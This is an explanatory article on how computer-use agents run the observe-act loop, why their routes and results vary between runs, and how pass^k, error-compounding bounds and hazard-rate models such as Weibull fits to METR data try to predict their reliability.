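# The observe-act loop in computer-use agents, and why their behaviour is hard to predict

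## How a computer-use agent works: look, choose, act, look again

A computer-use agent is an AI model connected to a screen, mouse and keyboard, or to a browser, so that it can operate software. A person gives it a request in plain language, and the agent uses the same windows, buttons and forms that a person would. Developers use these agents when a program has no API (an interface that lets other software call it directly). AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, also describes using them to test the interface that customers see.

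A computer-use agent looks at the screen, chooses an action, looks at what has changed, and repeats this cycle until it judges the task finished. This is called the observe-act loop. The agent has no list of steps prepared in advance. The loop lets it handle pages that nobody described to it beforehand, but also makes it hard to predict, because each action depends on what the previous one brought up on the screen. The same request can lead to different clicks, results, and changes to the user's files and accounts on different days.

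### One turn of the loop

The model is a large language model that can also read images. An ordinary program called the harness takes screenshots, carries out actions, keeps the history and enforces limits. The model produces only text, and the harness converts some of that text into mouse and keyboard input.

A turn begins when the harness makes an observation by capturing the screen or reading the interface as text. The harness sends the observation to the model along with the user's request and the history of the run. The model writes its reasoning and then an action in a fixed format, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing a string, scrolling down or calling another tool. The harness performs the action, waits for the interface to respond and makes a new observation. The wait is half a second in the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for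 the company's Claude models. The run ends when the model replies without requesting an action, which the harness treats as a sign that the work is done, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, condense the model's part into one expression:

P(Aₜ | Oₜ, (Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁), …, (Aₜ₋ₙ, Oₜ₋ₙ), instruction)

Here Aₜ is the action at turn t, Oₜ is the observation, and n is the number of past turns that the harness still supplies. The expression gives a probability for every possible action, so even a complete record of the input does not determine which action follows. It also leaves out the true state of the computer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) makes both points with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard tool of decision theory. In the paper's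 version, the computer has a state, the agent receives only an observation of it, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what the agent will do and how the computer will respond.

### An example: filing a hotel receipt

Suppose a user types: "Enter the receipt from my Lyon hotel into the expense form." One run might go like this.

| Turn | What the screenshot shows | What the model does |
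|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inbox | Clicks the message from the hotel |
| 2 | The top of the receipt, dated 04/03/2026; the total lies below the edge of the window | Scrolls down |
| 3 | The total, €312.40 | Switches to the browser tab with the expense form |
| 4 | The form, half covered by a cookie banner | Clicks "Reject all" |
| 5 | The empty form | Types the hotel's name, the amount and 04/03/2026, then clicks Save |
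| 6 | The same form, with a red note beside the date: use YYYY-MM-DD | Replaces the date with 2026-03-04 and clicks Save |
| 7 | "Expense saved" | Writes a closing message and requests no action |

The agent had no warning about the banner or the date format, but it got past both because it looked at the screen after acting. At turn 4 it could also have clicked "Accept all" or scrolled until the banner was out of the way. At turn 6 it had to decide what 04/03 meant. A French hotel writes the day first, so the stay was on 4 March. If the agent had read the date the American way, it would have typed 2026-04-03, the form would have accepted it, and the last screenshot would have looked the same.

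A fixed script for this job would open the form, click the date field, type the date and click Save, in that order. If it clicks at stored coordinates, it hits the banner, and its typing goes to whatever field has keyboard focus, or nowhere. Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, first checks that the target is visible, stable and able to receive a click, as AI Engineer describes, so a script built on it would wait and then stop with an error. At the date, a fixed script types the wrong format, clicks Save and moves on to the next receipt with nothing saved, unless its author added a check.

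An author who knows about both obstacles can write a branch for each, and the script will then get past them the same way every time. The script will still break on anything its author didn't foresee, but a colleague can read it and work out beforehand what it will do on a given page, including how it will break. The agent's decision at turn 4 can't be predicted this way, because no line of code contains it.

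### What the agent cannot see

A screenshot records the pixels of one region at one moment. It leaves out whatever lies below the edge of the window or behind another window. On a Mac, Anthropic's desktop product operates on the user's own screen and hides the other applications while it works. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the application has stored what the user typed. Between typing and saving at turn 5, for example, the screen shows a completed expense claim that is not yet in the company's database.

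Some dropdown menus come from the operating system rather than the web page, so a capture of the browser's contents doesn't include them. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives this as a case where the agent appears to be failing, but the menu it needs is missing from the picture.

Loading pages cause trouble too. Many sites first send a page that looks finished and attach the code behind its buttons a moment later. AI Engineer points to clicks that arrive before the page can respond to them, and to typed text that vanishes once the code is attached. The agent also misses any notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots. For this reason, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the October 2024 post that introduced the ability, compares the agent's view to a flipbook.

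Reading the interface as text avoids some of these problems but introduces others. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can receive the accessibility tree, the description of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers. Each line gives an element, its label and a reference such as "ref_4", which the model can use to click the element without finding it in an image. The reference still works if the layout shifts, whereas stored coordinates would miss. But the tree contains little about drawings, video, remote desktops or frames from other sites, and references stop working once the page changes substantially. In one demonstration that AI Engineer recounts, an advertisement's "sponsored" label was visible in the screenshot but missing from the page structure given to the agent, because the label was part of an image.

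The agent also can't keep every screenshot it takes. Each one takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and a model that can take in 200,000 tokens runs out of room in well under 100 screenshots. Anthropic's 2026 guide suggests that the harness keep the three latest images and, each time another 25 accumulate, replace the older ones with a note that an image was omitted. The company considers this sufficient for runs of fewer than about 50 actions. It recommends having a model summarise the history for longer runs, and tells developers to preserve every user instruction word for word, because an agent that loses its instructions drifts away from the task.

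If the same user has forty receipts, then by the thirtieth the harness may have dropped the screenshot that showed the form rejecting the date. Unless the model noted the problem or a summary recorded it, the agent will run into the same red note again. Two runs can therefore act differently on identical screens because their harnesses have kept different records of earlier steps.

### Where chance enters

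The most obvious source of unpredictability is the way a language model generates text. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and, in the usual setting, draws one token at random according to them. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace the consequences for an agent. A different token changes the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it may make an agent call a different tool, which changes everything the agent observes afterwards. If the model gives "Reject" a probability of 0.6 and "Accept" 0.35 at the cookie banner (invented figures), about one run in three will accept the cookies and have a different history from the other runs from that point on.

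This randomness can be removed in principle. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and Hydari and Iqbal show that fixing the generator's state, the model, its input and the numerical environment fully determines the output. It is simpler to set the "temperature", which controls how random the draws are, to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token.

In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order of the additions. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied,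 a difference that small can change which one the model picks, so an agent's click can depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

Rounding, like sampling, matters most when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities across several processor types, batch sizes and models. It found almost no effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

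Providers could run their models with arithmetic that gives the same results at any batch size, but this is slower. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens a second with the usual arithmetic. When one request required exact repeatability, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why such settings are largely used for debugging.

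The page itself can also change. The banner may load before or after the screenshot, and a new email can push the hotel's message down one row. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed for the random number generator will not keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. AI Engineer cites a June 2025 study by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang of one agent on 37 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs in real desktop software. Planning and reflection took up roughly 75 to 94 per cent of the elapsed time. This lengthens the time between a screenshot and the click based on it, giving the page more time to change.

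Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give two causes besides chance for differences between runs: requests that can be read in several ways, and agents that choose a different strategy each time. The user in the example never said whether to attach the receipt as a file, so one run may attach it and another may not, and both have done as asked. Strategy is hard to separate from chance, since a different plan often begins with a different randomly chosen word. The distinction is still useful because the causes need different remedies. Asking the user can clarify an unclear request, which a fixed seed cannot do, but it won't remove differences caused by rounding.

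### Origins

People have automated office software for decades, mostly by fixing the steps in advance. AI Engineer starts its history with Eager, a 1990 program by Allen Cypher that detected when a user was repeating a procedure and previewed the predicted next actions. In 2009 Tom Yeh, Tsung-Hsiang Chang and Robert Miller at MIT presented Sikuli, which let a script find a button by its picture instead of its coordinates. The script used the screen only to locate the next target, and the procedure stayed as its author wrote it. Commercial robotic process automation products, such as Microsoft's Power Automate, combine recorded and predefined steps.

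The loop in its present form owes most to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022), which had a language model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it adds text to the context on which the next action depends, and this helped. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the model beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site.

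The same paper reported that the method sometimes left the model repeating its previous thought and action, unable to break out of the cycle. Evidently, a history of the agent's own words can lead it to repeat itself as well as guide it. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs on a question-answering test and attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, a category that included these repetitions.

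ReAct worked on text, but in October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could work from screenshots. Anthropic had trained it on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and had taught it to count pixels so that it would click in the right place. It completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, while people complete 70 to 75 per cent. When Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it switched from a coding task to looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

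OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the agent's loop as perception, reasoning and action, and reports a score of 38.1 per cent on OSWorld. The best agents have since passed the human baseline on that test.

### How a current product runs the loop

In Anthropic's documentation as of the start of December 2026, the loop begins when a developer's application sends Claude the user's request and enables a set of 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, waiting, and zooming in on a region too small to read. Claude replies with one or more of these actions, and the application runs them in order and returns a result for each. If an action fails, the application skips the rest and reports them as not executed, and Claude plans again. The loop stops when a reply contains no action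 or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's simplified example.

Only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image. A click can return just "OK", which means that the harness sent the click, not that it reached the right button. A click on the wrong element also returns "OK", so the rule about skipping the rest of the group doesn't apply. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking, and offers developers a prompt that tells Claude to take a screenshot and judge the result after every step.

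Groups of actions became a standard part of the product in 2026. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents them as a way to finish in fewer calls, and quotes a customer whose longest insurance workflow went from 32 minutes to 13 on the new version. But grouping actions also means the agent looks at the screen less often. In turn 5 of the receipt example, the agent fills three fields and clicks Save without looking in between, so if the first click misses, it carries out the remaining actions with a mistaken view of what is on the screen. Anthropic had advised in May against grouping actions in unfamiliar situations, and in any task where a failure at the first action should change the plan.

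On the newest Claude models, removing an earlier screenshot invalidates the reasoning the model stored after it, so Anthropic now advises developers to avoid this where they can, and to shrink the images or have the history condensed instead.

OpenAI's current guide describes the same cycle, with a cap of 20 responses in its sample code, and Google documents a similar one for Gemini. An earlier edition of the guide, OpenAI's *Computer use*, mentions that the model often only asks for a screenshot on the first turn. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends a different kind of action, in which the model writes a short program, possibly with its own loops and conditions, and the harness runs it. The program resembles a fixed script, but the agent writes a new one on each run and no colleague has read it beforehand.

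OpenAI also cautions that the conversation and the browser store their state separately. Resuming a conversation does not restore a login or a half-completed form, so an agent can have its full history but find a different screen. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to check the real outcome of a run and not to rely on the model's closing message.

### Three things to predict

Before handing over the hotel receipt, a person might want to know what sequence of actions the agent will take (the route), whether the right expense will end up in the system (success), and what changes the agent will make that the task did not call for (side effects).

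An agent's route, result and side effects can easily vary independently. The agent can reject the cookies or scroll past the banner and still produce the same correct record. If it enters 3 April instead of 4 March, it fails, even though it follows the table above almost click for click. If it clicks Save twice because the page is slow, it may file the receipt correctly but also leave a duplicate claim. Of the two mishaps from 2024, the lost recording was a side effect, while the visit to Yellowstone was a detour on the route that did no harm apart from the time it took.

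They also need different evidence. The route is in the trace, the record of observations, reasoning and actions that a harness can save. Success shows in the final state of the application. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around customer-service conversations, scores a run by comparing the final database with the state it should be in, regardless of the steps the agent took. Side effects are the hardest to establish, because a tester has to know what else could have changed and check it.

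For success there are standard measures. The success rate is the share of runs that complete the task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The second formula asks how many of the possible groups of k runs consist entirely of successes, and the first subtracts the groups that consist entirely of failures. For a task solved in 7 of 10 runs they give:

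| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The task counts fully towards pass@10 and not at all towards pass^10. Pass@k suits work where somebody can inspect several attempts and keep the best, while pass^k is the better measure for an agent that files receipts unattended, since nobody will be there to discard a bad run. The zero in the last row is an estimate from only ten runs. If each run had an independent 70 per cent chance of succeeding, all ten would still succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

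OpenAI published real counts of this kind when it launched Operator, for a handful of prompts chosen to illustrate strengths and weaknesses. The agent created a shopping list in a to-do application in 10 of 10 attempts and found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in 3 of 10. It found a concert hall in London in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 when the prompt did not. The agent can do all of these tasks by pass@10, but only the shopping list by pass^10.

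An average over many tasks doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. An agent that always completes seven tasks in ten and never completes the other three has a success rate of 70 per cent, and so does an agent that completes every task seven times out of ten. Pass^10, the chance of completing a task in all of ten runs, is 70 per cent for the consistent agent and about 3 per cent for the erratic one. A user can predict the next run of a task from a single trial only with the consistent agent. These measures cover only success, so a run that files the receipt correctly but accepts every cookie on the way still counts as a pass.

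## What theory says about small differences and errors over many steps

Success rates and pass^k measure only how a batch of runs turned out. To understand how a single run reaches its result, or how the odds change if the job is thirty steps longer, researchers treat a run as a chain of uncertain steps and work out how small differences and errors add up.

### The loop as a decision process

The partially observable Markov decision process has four parts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set it out for computer use in nearly the same way. In slightly simplified notation:

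- The state sₜ is everything stored or running on the computer at turn t, including files, databases and open windows.
- The observation oₜ = Ω(sₜ) is the part of the state that the screenshot reveals.
- The agent draws its action aₜ from π(· | I, oₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where I is the user's request and Hₜ₋₁ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) is the whole history so far.
- The computer moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, drawn from T(· | sₜ, aₜ).

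"Markov" means that the computer's next state depends only on its present state and the action, however it got there. The agent's choice, by contrast, depends on its whole history. The chance of one exact run is the product of all these probabilities:

∏ₜ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, Hₜ₋₁) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes small, even when each of them is close to 1.

The two groups disagree about how random T is. Hu and colleagues treat it as deterministic once they have switched off automatic updates and notifications, because replaying a recorded series of actions then leads to the same state. In that setup, all the randomness comes from the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' random transition better describes a live website, where prices and adverts change by the minute.

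In this notation, the route is the sequence a₁, a₂, …, success is a score that somebody assigns to the finished run, and side effects are changes from the first state to the last that the user didn't ask for.

### How quickly routes diverge

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at ten points in a task, and takes its usual option 95 per cent of the time at each point. The probability that two runs make the same choice at a given point, whether usual or unusual, is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The probability that they agree at all ten is 0.905¹⁰, or about 37 per cent. So nearly two out of three pairs of runs will take different routes, even though the agent looks very regular at each choice.

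The calculation gives the probability that the two runs never separate. They have the same history until they separate, so the calculation doesn't require them to face the same choices afterwards. With 50 choices instead of ten, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent. If the agent takes the usual option 99 per cent of the time, the probability after 50 choices is 37 per cent.

A forecaster who knew the agent's habits perfectly would do somewhat better, since guessing the usual option at every step gives the right route with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60 per cent. Studying the agent further would not improve on that, because its departures from the usual option are random.

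Many of these differences, such as how the agent gets past a cookie banner, don't affect the result. Predicting success requires knowing how often the agent makes an error and what happens after an error.

### The simplest model of errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Solving for the length at which success falls to a level s gives

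n = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how much small gains per step are worth:

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the feasible length. A test of single clicks would barely separate an agent at 0.99 from one at 0.999, but the first has even odds of finishing a job of 69 steps and the second a job of 693. The right-hand column is more discouraging for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended, because raising the required success rate from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the feasible length by a factor of between six and seven.

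One of the two simplifying assumptions that Sinha and colleagues name in the formula is that accuracy is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model makes more errors when its history contains earlier ones. If p falls during a run, a forecast based on the early steps will be too high. If p instead differs between tasks, the average success rate falls more slowly with length than pⁿ predicts, because the easy tasks still succeed at lengths where the hard ones fail.

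The second assumption is that the agent never corrects itself. Suppose it makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but repairs half of those errors. Then only 0.5 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and the even-odds length doubles from 69 to 138 steps. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the length rises to 693, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the error rate and the repair rate, but a test of single steps measures only the error rate.

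### When a slip leads somewhere unfamiliar

One reason to expect errors to come in clusters is that developers often train agents to imitate recordings of experts completing tasks successfully. Experts seldom open the wrong menu, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do once it is open. An agent that makes this mistake is then in a situation it has hardly seen, where it is more likely to make another.

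Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Say that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Let J be the total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because a longer run has more mistakes and more steps for each mistake to affect. The imitator makes mistakes at a rate of about ε per step. In the worst case it never recovers, so each mistake adds cost on every remaining step, which is half the run on average. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows up to 10 units of extra cost over 100 steps and up to 40 over 200. If each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

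A bound of this kind describes the worst case, and real runs may do much better. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to constructed problems in which cost does grow with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without extra assumptions, no learning method can avoid this growth in general, even if the learner can consult the expert while it practises.

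Ross and colleagues also showed what the extra assumption could be. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now measured in the situations the imitator itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but when a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with T². Their remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reached, and add the answers to the training data.

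Later work found both better and worse cases. In experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), including some on Atari games, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length when the total reward stayed on the same scale. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that error can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous quantities, such as forces on a robot's joints, even if the system is stable by itself. Most clicks in software are probably closer to the first case, since a click three pixels off centre still presses the same button. But a wrong date saved to a database persists, and u can be large for errors of that kind.

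Evidence from computer-use agents is consistent with the basic idea. Hu and colleagues further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on clean successful runs. Its success rate on fresh tasks rose from 9.2 to 13.8 per cent, but the rate at which it rescued runs that had already gone wrong stayed at 0.35 per cent. Training the model on examples of recovery instead raised its rescue rate by about ten percentage points.

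### What looking again can repair

The observe-act loop lets an agent repair errors that a fixed script would carry forward, such as the rejected date in the receipt example. An agent that corrects itself can take many routes to the same record in the database, so its result may be fairly easy to predict even if its route is nearly impossible to predict.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) gives a way to quantify this by treating a run as an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between a few intermediate states until it reaches one of two that it can't leave, success or fatal failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that at each step an agent on track has a 2 per cent chance of finishing, a 1 per cent chance of making an error and a 97 per cent chance of carrying on. If every error is fatal, it finishes two tasks in three. Now suppose that an error only puts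 it off track, and that at each later step it has a 20 per cent chance of getting back and a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. It then recovers from four errors in five and finishes 91 per cent of its tasks, even though its chance of making an error at each on-track step hasn't changed.

The method estimates such probabilities from traces by sorting steps into types and counting how often one type follows another. On seven controlled collections of traces, the predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was within about five percentage points of the observed rate in held-out runs. Tran-Truong and Le have not yet tested it on raw traces from benchmarks such as τ-bench. The weak point is again the Markov assumption, which is that the next step depends only on the agent's present condition and not on how it got there. Agents act on their history, so the method includes a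 test of whether earlier steps still matter and gives a warning when they do.

To recover from an error, an agent also needs some sign that it has made one. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in which agents must survive and build in a simulated world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose chosen site the simulation rejected eventually found a valid one. The same agents tended to forget details of instructions they had read much earlier, and no error message reminded them of these.

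Hu and colleagues measured how often agents recover from their own errors on desktop tasks. They collected 619 failed runs from six models, found the decisive error in each, restored the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after it, and let the same model continue. Without any hint of the error, GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7 per cent of these situations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7 per cent. None of the 180 attempts that began 25 steps after the error succeeded. By then the screenshot of the error was gone, because the harness kept only the latest 20. These figures underestimate recovery in general, because the collection left out errors that agents caught and repaired themselves. They do suggest that agents can recover only for a limited time, which depends on how much of their history they still have.

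### How often to look

Looking again helps a lot, but robotics researchers have found that looking after every action is often not best. Many robot controllers predict a series of movements, carry out the first several without looking, and then look again. In practice, they often succeed most when they look at moderate intervals, and do badly when they look very often or go too long without looking. The usual explanation for why looking very often works badly has been compounding errors, since more decisions give more chances to make a mistake.

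Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested another explanation. Their controllers saw only the two most recent camera frames but had learned from people, who pause, make private plans and remember what they just did. Two frames don't show how long a pause has lasted. In simulated furniture assembly, a controller that looked very often would hover over a table leg and repeatedly line itself up without ever grasping it. In a simulated kitchen, one such controller approached a light switch, changed course towards a knob and hit it.

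To separate the explanations, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with demonstrations from a scripted expert whose every movement followed from the last two frames. The inverted U disappeared, and controllers did best when they looked after every action. When pauses and hidden plans were added to the script, the inverted U came back. Extra training data and expert corrections, which should both reduce compounding errors, changed the best interval only a little, except where data was very scarce. Longer memory changed it a lot. With human demonstrations and 16 to 20 frames of history, the best controllers looked again after every one or two actions.

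An agent that fills in three fields and clicks Save before its next screenshot is loosely similar to a robot arm that moves for half a second without new observations. If the finding carries over to these agents, a developer deciding how often an agent should look also has to consider how much history the harness keeps. An agent that looks constantly but has no record of its earlier steps may keep restarting the same subtask, because each restart looks reasonable from the current screen.

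### Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

Recovery and compounding errors have opposite effects on an agent's chance of success, so it would be useful to know which effect is larger as a run goes on. Statisticians who study survival times call the relevant quantity the hazard, the chance of a fatal error at the next step given that none has happened so far. If the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, the hazard is constant. Compounding errors would make it rise, and it would fall if the agent settled into the task.

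In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant hazard is enough to explain the best-known data, which come from the research organisation METR. METR ran AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and compared their success with the time people needed for the same tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-hour task therefore has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-hour task.

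If the proposal is right, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its half-life. METR had estimated these at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which would imply 6 per cent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

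In February 2026 Ord withdrew the proposal. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reported that another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of success at length t, and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises with t if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

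The choice between a constant hazard and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, a constant hazard implies a 99 per cent success rate on tasks of about 52 seconds, whereas the Weibull curve implies the same rate only on tasks of about 3 seconds. Ord added that another common curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a task length twenty times longer for 99 per cent success. He concluded that nobody knows these lengths with any confidence.

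Ord himself had raised a more basic problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The average hazard can fall over time even if the hazard in each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 1 per cent per step and the other half 10 per cent. At the first step the average hazard is 5.5 per cent. After 20 steps most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining attempts are mainly at easy tasks and their average hazard is 2.2 per cent. After 50 steps it is 1.1 per cent.

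*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives each task its own difficulty Z and models a run of length t as succeeding with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), so k here describes how the hazard changes within a single task. METR summarises an agent's results with the curve 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the half-success length and β the steepness. Zhao proved that for every k of at least β, some spread of difficulties produces exactly this curve, and that no spread does so for a smaller k. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2).

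Variation in difficulty always flattens the combined curve, so combining steep curves can produce a shallow one, but never the reverse. A steepness above 1 would therefore point to a rising hazard, if the model is right. But the combined curve can't establish that the hazard falls, however many tasks it includes.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task several times helps show how much difficulty varies between tasks, because all the runs of one task share its difficulty. Suppose an agent completes half its tasks every time and the other half 40 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is 70 per cent. Cubing that average gives 0.7³ = 34 per cent as an estimate of pass^3, the chance that three runs of a task all succeed. The real figure is the average of the cubes, (1³ + 0.4³) / 2, which is 53 per cent. The real figure is higher than the estimate unless every task is equally hard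 for the agent, and the gap depends on how much difficulty varies. Difficulty varies a good deal in METR's data. According to a count that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao used the same information to recover k. Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ). Since 2(t/s)ᵏ equals (2^(1/k) t/s)ᵏ, two runs at length t both succeed as often as a single run at length 2^(1/k) t. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two successes in a row are as likely as one success on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the equivalent task is only 1.4 times as long, and if it falls with k = 0.5, it is four times as long. One can therefore plot the rates of single and double success against task length and estimate k from the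 horizontal distance between the curves.

This works only if runs of the same task are independent and the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Reading k as a description of what happens during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if they were the whole task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success will drop steeply with length even if the hazard never rises during a run.

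Ordinary benchmark results can seldom show that this assumption is false. They record only whether a run completed its task, and each task has one length. As long as success declines with length, a single survival curve can fit the results, just as it would if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Testing the assumption requires recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed point along the way.

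### Four experiments on shared first steps

Zhao built a task for this purpose. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step multiplies the latest number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. A program can check every step. Each 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, with the same numbers, so any difference in results on those 24 steps must come from the task's length. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times at each length.

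| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
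| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The two replications belong to one experiment.

Most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave it the 48-entry lists but asked for only 24 steps, accuracy fell almost as far as when it had to do all 48. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt. They accounted for about half of the second model's drop. Asking for more steps also seemed to lower that model's accuracy, though that comparison involved a small change in the wording of the prompt as well.

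A separate check used only the 48-step runs, so it didn't need the prefix assumption. If the hazard were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. On this task, then, the hazard builds up faster in the second half, at least for some problems. But when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

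The experiments used arithmetic on lists, which is very different from filing receipts, and both models are small by current standards. The results show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they can't show whether it fails on METR's tasks, where jobs that take a person longer may or may not begin with longer documents and larger codebases.

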